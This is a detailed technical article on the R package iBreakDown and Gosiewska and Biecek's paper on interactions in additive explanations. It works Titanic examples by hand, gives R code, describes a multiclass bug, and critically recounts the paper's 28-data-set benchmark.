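# iBreakDown and the paper "Do Not Trust Additive Explanations"

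## What additive explanations are and why interactions matter

iBreakDown is a package for the statistical language R that explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. It takes a prediction, say a 78% chance that a company will fire a certain employee, and divides the gap between that figure and the model's average prediction among the input variables. Most tools of this sort give every variable one number of its own. iBreakDown can also give one number to a pair of variables that act jointly. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, set out the method and argued that the one-number-per-variable tools mislead when a model's variables do not act separately. Przemysław Biecek is a professor at both the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology. He leads MI².AI, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists from the two universities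 who build tools for examining predictive models. Alicja Gosiewska worked on explainable AI at Warsaw University of Technology, and *The Team*, the group's staff page, lists her among its alumni.

An instance-level explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular prediction. Someone who did not get a loan wants this kind of explanation, while the bank's auditors may care more about how the model behaves overall.

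Explanations of this kind usually start from a baseline, the model's average prediction over a data set. Now fix one variable at the value it has in the case at hand, let the others vary as they do in the data, and average the predictions again. The change is that variable's contribution. With f for the model and x* for the case, the contribution of variable i is

Δᵢ = E[f(x) | xᵢ = xᵢ*] − E[f(x)].

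An additive explanation gives each variable a single number for its effect on the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) formally defines an explanation as additive if it has the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₚzₚ, where each z is 1 when the variable is present and 0 when it is missing. No term depends on more than one z.

Additive explanations are a problem if the model contains an interaction, a joint effect of two or more variables that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a pair, Gosiewska and Biecek fix both variables together, take the change from the baseline, and subtract the two separate contributions, which gives Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ. This quantity is small in an additive model. In other models it can be large, and an additive explanation then has to assign it to one of the variables or split it between them.

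### How LIME, SHAP and Break Down produce their numbers

LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for any classifier. It first rewrites the case as a list of yes-or-no features. For tabular data, one might be "age falls in the same range as this person's age". It then makes many variants of the case by switching some features off, and collects the model's prediction for each. Finally, it picks a handful of features and fits a linear regression that gives more weight to variants close to the original case. The regression's coefficients are the explanation, and they need not add up to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggested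 estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users that estimate.

SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the variables, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The method fixes the variables one after another, in some order, at the case's values and records how far the average prediction moves when variable i is fixed. The Shapley value of variable i is the mean of these moves over all possible orders. Exact computation soon becomes impractical, because with p variables there are 2ᵖ⁻¹ sets that might come before variable i, which is over a million when p is 21. Software therefore samples orders or uses Kernel SHAP, a regression in the style of LIME with weights that make the coefficients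 Shapley values. SHAP is attractive because Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers add up exactly to the prediction, a missing variable gets zero, and a variable's number never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are already fixed. The theorem does not show whether an additive explanation suits a model with interactions.

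Break Down considers the variables in a single order. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, described a greedy search for that order. One of its two variants starts with no variables fixed, then fixes the one that brings the average prediction closest to the prediction for the case. It records the change and repeats the search among the remaining variables. The recorded changes therefore sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. In their example, a model of wine quality has a baseline of 5.613 and predicts 5.032 for one Portuguese wine. Low alcohol accounts for −0.318 of the difference, volatile acidity for −0.193, and nine smaller contributions for the rest. The Shapley values for the same wine are similar for alcohol (−0.31) but not for sulphates, which get −0.19 against Break Down's −0.07. Fixed acidity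 changes sign, from +0.02 in Break Down to −0.06.

In a linear model, each variable's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the variable's mean, regardless of the order in which the variables are considered. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula for SHAP when the variables are independent. Disagreement like that in the wine example appears when the model is not additive, and Staniak and Biecek conceded that splitting a prediction among separate variables "will not work well" for models with heavy interactions.

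### Men on the Titanic, worked by hand

A small table counting the males who survived the sinking of the Titanic shows what goes wrong. It comes from *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter in the online draft of the textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*.

| | Boys (0–16) | Adults (17+) | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
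| Other | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
| Total | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

A hypothetical model predicts, for each male, the survival rate of his cell in the table. For a boy in second class, it predicts 91.7%. The baseline is 20.5%, so an explanation of his prediction has to account for a difference of 71.2 points.

Suppose we fix class first. The rate for all second-class males is 13.5%, so second class contributes −7.0 points. The rate for second-class boys is 91.7%, so age contributes +78.2 points. If we instead fix age first, the rate for all boys is 40.7%, so age contributes +20.2 points. Adding second class then raises the rate to 91.7%, so class contributes +51.0 points.

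Travelling in second class counts against the boy in one calculation and in his favour in the other, and both calculations are correct. The −7.0 comes from comparing second-class males with all males, nearly all of whom were adults. The +51.0 comes from comparing second-class boys with boys in general. A reader who sees a chart with only one of these values can't tell that the other exists.

If we add the effects of class and age, each measured separately from the baseline, the boy's chance would be 20.5 − 7.0 + 20.2 = 33.7%. It is actually 91.7%, so the interaction is about 58 points. (The draft chapter has 57 because it misprints 91.7 as 90.7 at this step.) The variable that comes second gets all 58 points, so age gets 20.2 + 58.0 = 78.2 if class comes first, and class gets −7.0 + 58.0 = 51.0 if age comes first.

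With two variables there are only two orders, so the Shapley values take a moment to compute.

| | Second class | Being a boy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class fixed first | −7.0 | +78.2 | +71.2 |
| Age fixed first | +51.0 | +20.2 | +71.2 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | +22.0 | +49.2 | +71.2 |

The average gives each variable half of the interaction, or 29 points. An even split is reasonable if each variable must have one number, and it no longer depends on an arbitrary order. But a reader who sees only +22.0 for second class will probably conclude that it was moderately good for males, which is true of neither adults nor boys. Among adults, the survival rate in second class was 13.0 points lower than in the rest of the table, while among boys it was 59.8 points higher. iBreakDown would instead fix class and age in one step and show a single bar of +71.2 for the pair.

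The example is limited as historical evidence because there were only twelve boys in second class, and one more death among them would have lowered their survival rate from 91.7% to 83.3%. The software would also produce slightly different figures from the same table. Break Down sets class to "second" for every male in the data, leaves his age unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. This gives 11.8%, whereas the table's average over only the second-class males is 13.5%. The figures differ because boys made up a larger share of second-class males (6.7%) than of all males (4.7%). The two calculations agree when the variables are independent.

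What happens here with two variables holds for any number. Gosiewska and Biecek state the general result: a variable's Shapley value is the average of its Break Down contributions over all orders. A short derivation shows why. The usual formula for the Shapley value of variable i runs over every set S of the other variables. For each set it takes the change in the average prediction when variable i joins S, and multiplies it by the weight

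|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

There are p! orders of p variables. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the variables after i in (p − |S| − 1)! ways, so the weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before variable i. Break Down records the same change for variable i in each of those orders, so the weighted sum over sets is a plain average over orders. With two variables, both weights are one half, as in the table.

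Lundberg and Lee had already described SHAP values as averages over all possible orderings. Gosiewska and Biecek looked at the spread of the contributions behind each average, since a wide spread is a sign that one number is a poor summary. They call this spread, measured over random orderings, explanation-level uncertainty. For second class, the +22.0 is the mean of −7.0 and +51.0.

### Origin of the package and versions of the paper

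Biecek announced a first remedy for interactions in September 2018, three months before the article on breakDown, the package that implements Break Down, came out. In SmarterPoland.pl's *Break Down* (2018), he introduced a new package function that identifies pairwise interactions. His example uses artificial personnel data and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For one employee, the forest predicts a 0.778 probability of dismissal, against a baseline of 0.386. Working hours contribute +0.231 and salary −0.216, but the largest contribution, +0.397, comes from the combination of being 58 years old and male. The title of the function's manual page, R Documentation's *Model Agnostic Experimental Approach to Break Down Plots with Interactions*, still describes the approach as experimental.

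The new approach soon got its own package. Its code repository dates from 17 October 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The changelog from ModelOriented (2023), the group's account for its software, shows that the developers forked the code from breakDown and named it breakDown2, then iBreakDown. They also replaced the greedy search, which looked for the next variable afresh at every step, with a single ranking of the variables that the code then follows. Without interactions, the running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of variables rather than to its square. The first release on CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, followed on 3 April 2019, according to the version history at R Observatory's *iBreakDown* (2023).

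The paper also had a different title at first. Gosiewska and Biecek posted it in March 2019 as *iBreakDown: Uncertainty of Model Explanations for Non-additive Predictive Models*. In that version they already separated explanation-level uncertainty from model-level uncertainty, and reported that adding interactions reduces the former. The December 2019 version has the current, blunter title and includes a benchmark on 28 data sets. Older references, including the one in the draft textbook chapter, cite the paper under its first title.

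## Computing and reading a break-down plot with interactions

To draw a break-down plot, iBreakDown first chooses a path, the order in which it fixes variables and pairs of variables at their values for the case being explained. It chooses the path by comparing averages of the model's predictions. Then it follows the path and records how much the average prediction changes at each step.

### The algorithm

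A(J) is the model's average prediction when the variables in the set J are fixed at the case's values. A(∅), with nothing fixed, is the baseline. Gosiewska and Biecek set out the following procedure.

1. For each variable i, compute its contribution from the baseline, Δᵢ = A(i) − A(∅).
2. For each pair, compute the joint contribution, Δᵢⱼ = A(i, j) − A(∅).
3. Subtract the two single contributions to get the pair's interaction score, sᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ.
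4. Put all the Δᵢ and all the sᵢⱼ in one list and sort it by absolute size.
5. Go down the list. Add an entry to the path if none of its variables is on the path yet, and otherwise skip it.
6. Follow the path. If J is the set of variables fixed so far and I is the next variable or pair, the contribution of I is A(J ∪ I) − A(J).

The plot shows only the numbers from step 6. As in Break Down, they sum to the prediction minus the baseline, because after the last step every row of the data matches the case in every variable, so the average prediction is the prediction for the case.

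Under steps 4 and 5, a pair can enter the path only if its interaction score is larger than the single contribution of each variable. Otherwise, one of the two variables comes earlier in the list, enters alone and blocks the pair. The method is therefore good at finding interactions between variables with small individual effects, but it can miss a large interaction if one of the variables also has a large individual effect.

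The paper's formulas define A(J) as a conditional expectation. Its pseudocode and the helper functions in iBreakDown's *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable attributions* use replacement instead. They write the case's value into every row before averaging, as in the earlier calculation of 11.8% for second-class males.

Replacement can create unrealistic data when variables are related. Setting the fare to 72 for everyone on the Titanic gives deck crew expensive tickets, and the average then includes the model's predictions for such people. However, replacement also gives an additive model an interaction score of exactly zero, even if its variables are correlated, because changing two columns together shifts the average by the sum of the shifts from changing each alone. A true conditional expectation would not guarantee a score of zero.

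### The 8-year-old in first class

*Explanatory Model Analysis* has a worked example in its chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*. A random forest with seven variables predicts a survival probability of 0.422 for an 8-year-old boy who travelled first class, paid a fare of 72, boarded at Southampton and had no relatives aboard. The baseline is 0.235. Seven variables and 21 pairs make a list of 28 entries, which starts like this:

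| Entry | Average prediction | Change from baseline | Interaction score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.505 | +0.270 | | Enters the path |
| Fare and class | 0.333 | +0.098 | −0.231 | Enters the path |
| Class | 0.420 | +0.185 | | Skipped |
| Fare and age | 0.484 | +0.249 | −0.164 | Skipped |
| Fare | 0.379 | +0.143 | | Skipped |
| Gender | 0.110 | −0.125 | | Enters the path |

First class alone raises the average by 0.185 and the fare alone by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. The score is 0.098 − 0.185 − 0.143, or about −0.231 using unrounded values. According to the chapter, 72 was a high fare for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so the combination suggests a cheap first-class ticket. The averages fit this explanation, since the average for both (0.333) is lower than for either one alone. If fare and class merely carried the same information,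 we would expect adding the second to leave the average unchanged.

The score for the pair of fare and age is also larger than gender's contribution, but the pair doesn't appear in the plot because age is already on the path. Two variables can therefore interact in the model even if the plot has no bar for the pair.

The rest of the list adds the port of embarkation, then siblings and spouses, then parents and children. The full path is:

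| Bar | Average after this step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (baseline) | 0.235 | |
| Eight years old | 0.505 | +0.269 |
| Fare of 72 in first class | 0.544 | +0.039 |
| Male | 0.461 | −0.083 |
| Boarded at Southampton | 0.458 | −0.002 |
| No siblings or spouse aboard | 0.452 | −0.006 |
| No parents or children aboard | 0.422 | −0.030 |

(Last digits differ slightly between the two tables because of rounding.)

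### What the pair's bar contains

The bar for fare and class shows +0.039, which is the change in the average prediction when both variables are set to the boy's values after age has already been set to his. This differs from the pair's interaction score (−0.231) and its joint contribution (+0.098). Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that a pair's bar combines the main effects with the interaction, and they list separating them as future work.

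The published averages are enough to take this bar apart. With age fixed, the average is 0.505. Fixing class next gives 0.591, fixing fare next gives 0.484, and fixing both gives 0.544. So there are two ways to split the bar:

| After age | Class | Fare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class fixed first | +0.086 | −0.047 | +0.039 |
| Fare fixed first | +0.060 | −0.021 | +0.039 |

The interaction between class and fare that remains after age is 0.039 − 0.086 + 0.021 = −0.026, about a ninth of the −0.231 score that put the pair on the path. The difference comes from a three-way interaction of about +0.205 between age, fare and class, which cancels most of that score. A cheap first-class ticket lowers the forest's prediction substantially on average, but hardly at all once every passenger's age is set to eight. For this boy, separate bars for class and fare would have been nearly as good, and swapping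 their order would have changed their values by only 0.026.

I think this is the main weakness of the method, and it follows from the design.

The algorithm measures every interaction from the baseline, but it may draw the pair's bar much further along the path, where the interaction can have a different size.

The pair's bar also depends on which variables come before it. If fare and class came first, their bar would be +0.098, and the bar for age would shrink from +0.269 to +0.211. Fixing a pair in one step removes the arbitrary choice of which of its two variables comes first, but the rest of the order must still be chosen.

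### A short R session

The following code fits a forest to the Titanic data and explains the prediction for the same boy. It adapts the example in Biecek (2023), *General introduction*, which shows only the additive version.

```r
library("DALEX")         # Titanic data and explain()
library("randomForest")
library("iBreakDown")

people <- na.omit(titanic)
vars <- c("class", "gender", "age", "sibsp",
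          "parch", "fare", "embarked")

set.seed(1)
forest <- randomForest(survived == "yes" ~ class + gender + age +
                         sibsp + parch + fare + embarked,
                       data = people)

boy <- people[1, vars]
boy[1, ] <- list("1st", "male", 8, 0, 0, 72, "Southampton")

ex <- explain(forest, data = people[, vars],
              y = as.numeric(people$survived == "yes"))

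bd <- break_down(ex, boy, interactions = TRUE)
bd
plot(bd)
```

The numbers will not match the textbook's, and the path may differ too, because this is a different forest. In Biecek's run, the baseline was 0.324 and the prediction was 0.443.

The plot runs from top to bottom. The first bar, labelled "intercept", is the average prediction, which need not equal the average outcome. For the textbook's forest, *R Code Examples* gives a mean prediction of 0.235 and a mean residual of 0.087, so the actual survival rate was about 0.322. Each later bar starts where the previous one stopped. "Gender = male, −0.083" means that the average prediction falls by 0.083 when everyone's gender is set to male, after everyone has already been set to age eight, first class and a fare of 72, but the boy's own chance would not necessarily have been 0.083 higher if he were a girl. The last bar is the prediction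 for the boy.

The bars are not always in order of size. For the boy, having no parents or children aboard comes last because it changes the average by only −0.003 from the baseline, but its bar is −0.030, larger than the two before it.

Bars for different people are hard to compare because each person gets a separate path. The textbook explains the same forest's prediction for Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class who paid 25 and boarded at Cherbourg. His plot starts with class (+0.185) and gender (−0.124), followed by a different pair from the boy's, port and fare, which together add 0.107. Henry's age bar (−0.125) comes after these, whereas the boy's age bar starts from the baseline.

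### Settings

The package manual, *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* (Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, 2023), shows that iBreakDown's main function, `break_down()`, leaves interactions off by default. It therefore produces an ordinary additive explanation unless the user sets `interactions = TRUE`. Calling `local_interactions()` directly also includes interactions, and DALEX users can set `type = "break_down_interactions"`.

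`interaction_preference` (1 by default) multiplies the interaction scores before the ranking. It changes the path but not how the code computes each bar. With a value of 2, the boy's fare and class pair would score 0.462 and rank above age, which gives the alternative bars of +0.098 and +0.211 described above. The manual specifies an integer, but the code only multiplies by the value, so 0.5 also works and makes pairs rarer in the path.

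High values of the preference can mislead. An example from ModelOriented sets it to 500 for a logistic regression that has no interaction terms, and the plot shows fare and gender as a pair with −0.125. In the additive explanation of the same prediction, in ModelOriented's *plotD3 break down*, gender has −0.107 and fare −0.018, which also total −0.125. The totals match because a pair's bar always equals the sum of the two bars that would replace it at the same place in the path, so the bar alone is no evidence of an interaction.

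`order` replaces the automatic ranking with a path of the user's choice, which is the simplest way to compare several cases. For the boy, one could write:

```r
break_down(ex, boy, interactions = TRUE,
           order = c("fare:class", "age", "gender",
                     "embarked", "sibsp", "parch"))
```

A pair's name must put the later column first, so "fare:class" works here and "class:fare" does not. The code silently skips any name it cannot find, and it never adds variables that the user leaves out. In both cases the bars no longer sum to the prediction, although the last bar still shows the correct value.

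By default, the plotting function shows at most ten variables or pairs and combines the rest into one bar, where large contributions of opposite sign can cancel. The user can change this limit with `max_features`. Setting `min_max` fixes the axis range, which makes plots easier to compare. With `keep_distributions = TRUE` in the calculation and `plot_distributions = TRUE` in the plot, the chart shows the distribution of predictions for all rows after each step, not only their average.

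`plotD3()` draws an interactive version for a web browser. `describe()` turns the explanation into a few English sentences. *Explanations in natural language* includes an example where a prediction of 0.151 is described as below the average, with gender as the most important reason. Biecek and colleagues distinguish four situations for this text: a prediction well above the average, one well below it, one near it because important variables offset each other, and one near it because no variable matters much. The cut-off is unrelated to statistical significance and is set by the argument `nonsignificance_treshold` (spelled this way in the code), which defaults to 0.15.

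### Where the code departs from the paper

iBreakDown's interaction function, *Model Agnostic Sequential Variable Attributions with Interactions*, mostly follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's loop visits every pair twice, as (i, j) and (j, i), while the code computes each pair once. The code also has a preference multiplier, which is not in the pseudocode. If a model returns several outputs, such as a probability for each of three classes, the code builds a separate path for each output.

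This last feature has a serious bug. The function selects the predictions for class k with `predictions[k]`. When the predictions form a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each class, R returns only the k-th entry of the first column instead of the whole k-th column. The "average" is then one person's probability of belonging to the first class.

The fault is visible in the output that ModelOriented published for a 58-year-old man in the personnel data:

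| Class | Intercept | Intercept plus all bars | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | 0.846 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| OK | 0.990 | 0.778 | 0.218 |
| Promoted | 0.990 | 0.778 | 0.004 |

Average probabilities for three exclusive classes must sum to 1, but these intercepts sum to 2.826. The bars lead to 0.778 in all three cases because all three paths use the probability of being fired. The additive function does not have this problem. In a similar example, its intercepts are 0.379, 0.280 and 0.341, which sum to 1. ModelOriented's changelog lists a multiclass fix in version 2.1.2 (December 2023), but the fix was to the additive function.

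Users can avoid the fault by explaining one class at a time, with a prediction function that returns a single column:

```r
explain(model, data = X,
        predict_function = function(m, d)
          predict(m, d, type = "prob")[, "fired"])
```

### Cost and limits

With p variables, the ranking needs p averages for the single variables and p(p − 1)/2 for the pairs, or p(p + 1)/2 in total. The baseline and the path add at most p + 1 more. Each average requires a prediction for every row of the data. The boy's explanation takes 35 averages, or about 77,000 predictions on a data set of 2,207 people, while the additive version takes 15 averages. With 100 variables, the ranking alone takes 5,050 averages, or about five million predictions on 1,000 rows. A model with three output classes triples the work. Sampling rows at random saves time but makes the averages noisier.

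The package considers only pairs of variables. Gosiewska and Biecek note that the method extends to larger groups, but with 20 variables there are 1,140 possible triples, compared with 190 pairs. Each variable can also appear only once, so a plot can't show that fare interacts with both class and age, even when both scores are large, as they are for the boy.

The algorithm does not test whether an interaction score differs from zero by more than chance. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* warns that the ranking becomes more random when the data set is small. A small error in one average can change the whole plot, because it can determine whether an entry is included in the path. If noise had pushed the score for fare and class from 0.231 to below the 0.185 for class alone, class and fare would have entered separately, and the boy's plot would have shown no interaction.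 Repeating the calculation on several random samples of rows is an easy way to check whether a pair keeps its place in the ranking.

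## Testing the claim that additive explanations mislead

Gosiewska and Biecek argue that additive explanations suffer from inconsistency, uncertainty and infidelity. Inconsistency means that different methods give different numbers for the same prediction. Uncertainty means that the number a variable gets depends on the order in which the method takes the variables. Infidelity means that the explanation leaves out part of what the model does. They illustrate all three with one Titanic passenger, then count interactions in models of 28 data sets to find out how common the problems are.

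### One boy, four explanations

The passenger is a 2-year-old boy in second class. A random forest that uses only age, sex and ticket class gives him a survival probability of 0.964. Gosiewska and Biecek explain this prediction with LIME, with SHAP, and with Break Down in two orders:

| Method | Class | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.41 |
| SHAP | +0.24 | +0.41 | −0.09 |
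| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.07 | +0.81 | −0.19 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.19 |

The two Break Down rows are the best evidence here. They use the same model, data set and method and differ only in the order of the variables, yet second class contributes −6.6 percentage points before age and +48 after it. That can't happen with an additive model. With sex already fixed, the interaction between class and age is therefore 54.6 points. The interaction calculated by hand from the table of male passengers was 58 points, so the forest seems to have learned roughly what is in the data.

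The disagreement between LIME and SHAP is much weaker evidence that additive explanations mislead. The two methods measure different things, so they can disagree even on an additive model, where Gosiewska and Biecek write that they would give similar results. LIME's coefficient for "male" compares males with females, while SHAP compares males with the average over all passengers, most of whom were male. If being male lowers the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in an additive model, and 65% of the passengers in the data are male, LIME's coefficient will be about −50, while the SHAP value will be −50 × (1 − 0.65) = −17.5. Both numbers are correct, and they differ even though the model has no interactions.

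The signs in the LIME row are also odd. They imply that being male raised the boy's chance of survival and being two years old lowered it. All three signs are the reverse of SHAP's, as they would be if the row gave effects on the probability of death instead of survival. Flipping them would give +0.16 for age, −0.41 for sex and +0.03 for class, and the two methods would then differ only in the size of the effects. This explanation is a guess, but the mistake is easy to make with a two-class model. Until someone rules it out, the conflict of signs is weak evidence that additive explanations mislead.

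LIME may give age a small value because it first divides numerical variables into ranges with similar numbers of people. Boys up to 16 were under 5% of the males in the earlier table, so a range covering a quarter of the passengers, for example, would group a toddler with many adults.

To argue that additive explanations are unfaithful to the model, Gosiewska and Biecek compare the two Break Down charts with an iBreakDown chart that combines age and class into one bar of +53.5 points. The bars in each chart for the boy must add up to 55.6 points, which leaves about +2 for sex in the iBreakDown chart, compared with −19 in both Break Down charts.

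Sex's contribution changes sign because sex comes first in both additive charts and last in the iBreakDown chart. Setting everyone's sex to male lowers the average prediction by 19 points, but if everyone is two years old and in second class, it raises the average from 94.3% to 96.4%. Sex therefore interacts with the other two variables, which the iBreakDown chart can't show. If sex had come first, the bar for age and class would have been +74.6. Gosiewska and Biecek criticize additive explanations because a contribution can change sign with the order of the variables, but their own method, iBreakDown, has the same fault in this example.

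"Do Not Trust Additive Explanations" also never measures fidelity. It argues from the stories that a reader might tell about each chart, and concludes that the joint bar better reflects how the model works. The joint bar does stop the reader from thinking that second class was simply bad or simply good. But it gives no separate number for class, so someone who wants to know how much class mattered for this boy gets a better answer from the second Break Down order. Class comes last in that order, so its +48 is the difference between the model's prediction for him and the average prediction for boys of his age with their class drawn at random from the data.

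### The spread over random orders

To measure how much a contribution depends on the order of the variables, Gosiewska and Biecek draw random orders, run Break Down on each, and record each variable's contributions. The mean of a variable's contributions estimates its Shapley value. They measure explanation-level uncertainty by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their example chart uses 100 orders and shows the interquartile range as a thick line and the full range as a thin one.

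In the package, `break_down_uncertainty()` does this with ten orders by default. `shap()` is a shortcut to the same function with 25 orders, and adds the average. With the objects from the earlier R session:

```r
u <- break_down_uncertainty(ex, boy, B = 100)
plot(u)                       # a box plot for each variable

s <- shap(ex, boy, B = 100)   # the same, plus the averages
plot(s)
```

Gosiewska and Biecek misleadingly call the procedure bootstrapping. A bootstrap draws new samples from the data to estimate how much a result would change with different data. The code in *Explanation Level Uncertainty of Sequential Variable Attribution* keeps the model and the data fixed and shuffles only the order of the variables.

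The spread is therefore not sampling error. In the hand-worked table, the two contributions of second class have a standard deviation of 29 points. Drawing more orders reduces the standard error of the Shapley estimate, from 29/√25 = 5.8 points with 25 random orders to 2.9 with 100, but the two contributions stay 58 points apart. A narrow box does not mean the contribution would be the same with other passengers in the data or after retraining the forest.

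The interquartile range can also miss an interaction almost completely. Suppose a model has five independent variables and predicts 1 if all five match the case being explained and 0 otherwise, and only 1% of rows match on any one variable. Whichever variable comes last raises the average prediction from 0.01 to 1, while the four before it together add only 0.01. Each variable comes last in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.2, but its interquartile range is only about 0.01, even though the model is purely an interaction. The full range would reveal the problem if the sample included an order with the variable last. With the default of ten orders, a given variable has an 11% chance of never coming last.

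### Recounting the benchmark

For the benchmark, Gosiewska and Biecek chose 28 public data sets from the curated collection OpenML100, all with a yes-or-no outcome, no missing values and fewer than 100 variables. On each they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The three boosting models used trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single variable, so it cannot represent an interaction. Trees of depth 2 can combine two variables, and trees of depth 3 can combine three. They then used iBreakDown to explain 50 predictions from each model, 5,600 in all.

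In the May 2020 version of the paper, Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions. Their own tables give a much lower figure. For each model and data set, the tables list how many of the 50 explanations have no pair, one pair, two pairs and so on. Adding up the explanations with at least one pair gives:

| Model | With at least one pair | Explanations | Share |
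|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 | 1,400 | 51.1% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 1,400 | 46.4% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 1,400 | 33.3% |
| Boosting, depth 1 | 205 | 1,400 | 14.6% |
| Total | 2,036 | 5,600 | 36.4% |

Gosiewska and Biecek do not explain the gap. The December 2019 version has the same counts but not the 71%. Leaving out the depth-1 models raises the share only to 43.6%. Of the 112 combinations of model and data set, 82 (73.2%) have at least one explanation with a pair, which is close to the published 71%. "Do Not Trust Additive Explanations" concludes that the method found interactions in the majority of explanations, but this is true only of the random forests, where the share is just over half.

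Even the corrected share does not measure how often an additive explanation would mislead someone. The algorithm sets no minimum size for a pair's joint effect, so two unimportant variables with a tiny joint effect count as much as age and class on the Titanic. The ranking rule also hides some large interactions.

Three of the data sets, the MONK's problems, are artificial, so we know the rules behind them and can see both the strength and the weakness of the count. In the first, the answer is yes if variables 1 and 2 are equal, or if variable 5 is 1. Variables 1 and 2 have no effect separately, so nothing prevents the pair from entering the path. As a perfect detector would, iBreakDown found at least one pair in all 150 explanations of the forest and the deeper boosting models, and in none of the 50 for the depth-1 model.

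In the third problem, nearly all yes answers come from cases where variable 2 is not 3 and variable 5 is not 4. This is also an interaction, yet iBreakDown found no pair in any of the 200 explanations. The ranking rule is enough to explain the result. Variable 2 has three possible values and variable 5 has four, so if all combinations are equally common, the average is 2/3 × 3/4 = 50%. Setting variable 2 to 1 raises it by 25 points, setting variable 5 to 1 raises it by 17, and setting both raises it by 50. The interaction score is the remaining 8 points, which is less than variable 2's 25, so variable 2 enters the path first and blocks the pair.

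Gosiewska and Biecek single out the second MONK's problem, on which models with interactions predict much better than the depth-1 model. They write that the explanations of those models contain at least one interaction. This is true for the forest and for boosting at depth 3, but at depth 2, 32 of the 50 explanations in their table contain none. They also conclude from the benchmark that including interactions increases trust and reduces uncertainty, although the benchmark measured neither.

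### Interactions in models that should have none

The 205 explanations with pairs at depth 1 are a puzzle, since Gosiewska and Biecek describe these models as additive. They attribute the pairs to correlations in the data. That cannot be the reason if the algorithm works as in their pseudocode. Take any additive function,

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ),

and write ḡᵢ for the average of gᵢ over the data. Setting variable i to the case's value in every row changes only the term gᵢ, so

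Δᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ*) − ḡᵢ.

Setting variables i and j together changes only the terms gᵢ and gⱼ, so

Δᵢⱼ = gᵢ(xᵢ*) − ḡᵢ + gⱼ(xⱼ*) − ḡⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ.

The interaction score is therefore exactly zero, and the proof does not require the variables to be independent. Correlations could change the score only if it were computed with the conditional expectations in the paper's formulas, but neither the pseudocode nor the package uses those expectations.

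A likelier reason is the scale of the predictions. Boosting classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the sum to a probability p at the end. The conversion is not a straight line, so a model can be additive in log-odds and still have interactions in probability. Suppose that almost everyone in the data has log-odds of −4, and that two variables each raise them by 2:

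| Variables at the case's values | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Only one (either of the two) | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

Each variable alone adds 0.101 to the probability, but together they add 0.482, so the interaction is 0.28. This is larger than either separate effect, and iBreakDown would draw the two variables as a pair. The same thing may have happened with wdbc, a breast cancer data set that accounts for 42 of the 205 explanations. Classifiers separate its two classes almost perfectly, so their probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. Two variables that both push the probability towards the same end therefore can't add their full effects.

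Another 150 of the 205 explanations come from three data sets: spambase, electricity and bank-marketing. For each data set, all 50 explanations of the depth-1 model contain a pair, and for spambase and bank-marketing they each contain at least four pairs. But none of the 50 explanations of the depth-2 spambase model contains a pair, even though that model can represent interactions. This all-or-nothing pattern looks more like a fault in the calculation than a property of the models.

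Rounding in the package's code may be the cause. A boosting model with shallow trees may ignore some variables. Fixing such a variable changes no prediction, so its contribution should be zero, as should the interaction score of any two such variables. However, iBreakDown averages predictions with the R function `colMeans()` for single variables and with `mean()` for pairs and the baseline, and the results can differ in the last digit. If they differ by ε, each ignored variable has a contribution of ε and each pair of them has a score of −2ε. The pairs then rank higher, so the ignored variables enter the path two at a time, with bars that are practically zero. Because ε depends on the model's predictions for the data and not on the case being explained, this would happen in all 50 explanations or in none.

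The code described here is from version 2.1.2, which ModelOriented released in December 2023, four years after the benchmark first appeared, so the benchmark may have used a version that worked differently. Gosiewska and Biecek's benchmark code is public, and rerunning it could resolve the question. Switching to log-odds should remove the pairs that come from converting to probabilities, and setting a small minimum size for pairs should remove those that come from rounding.

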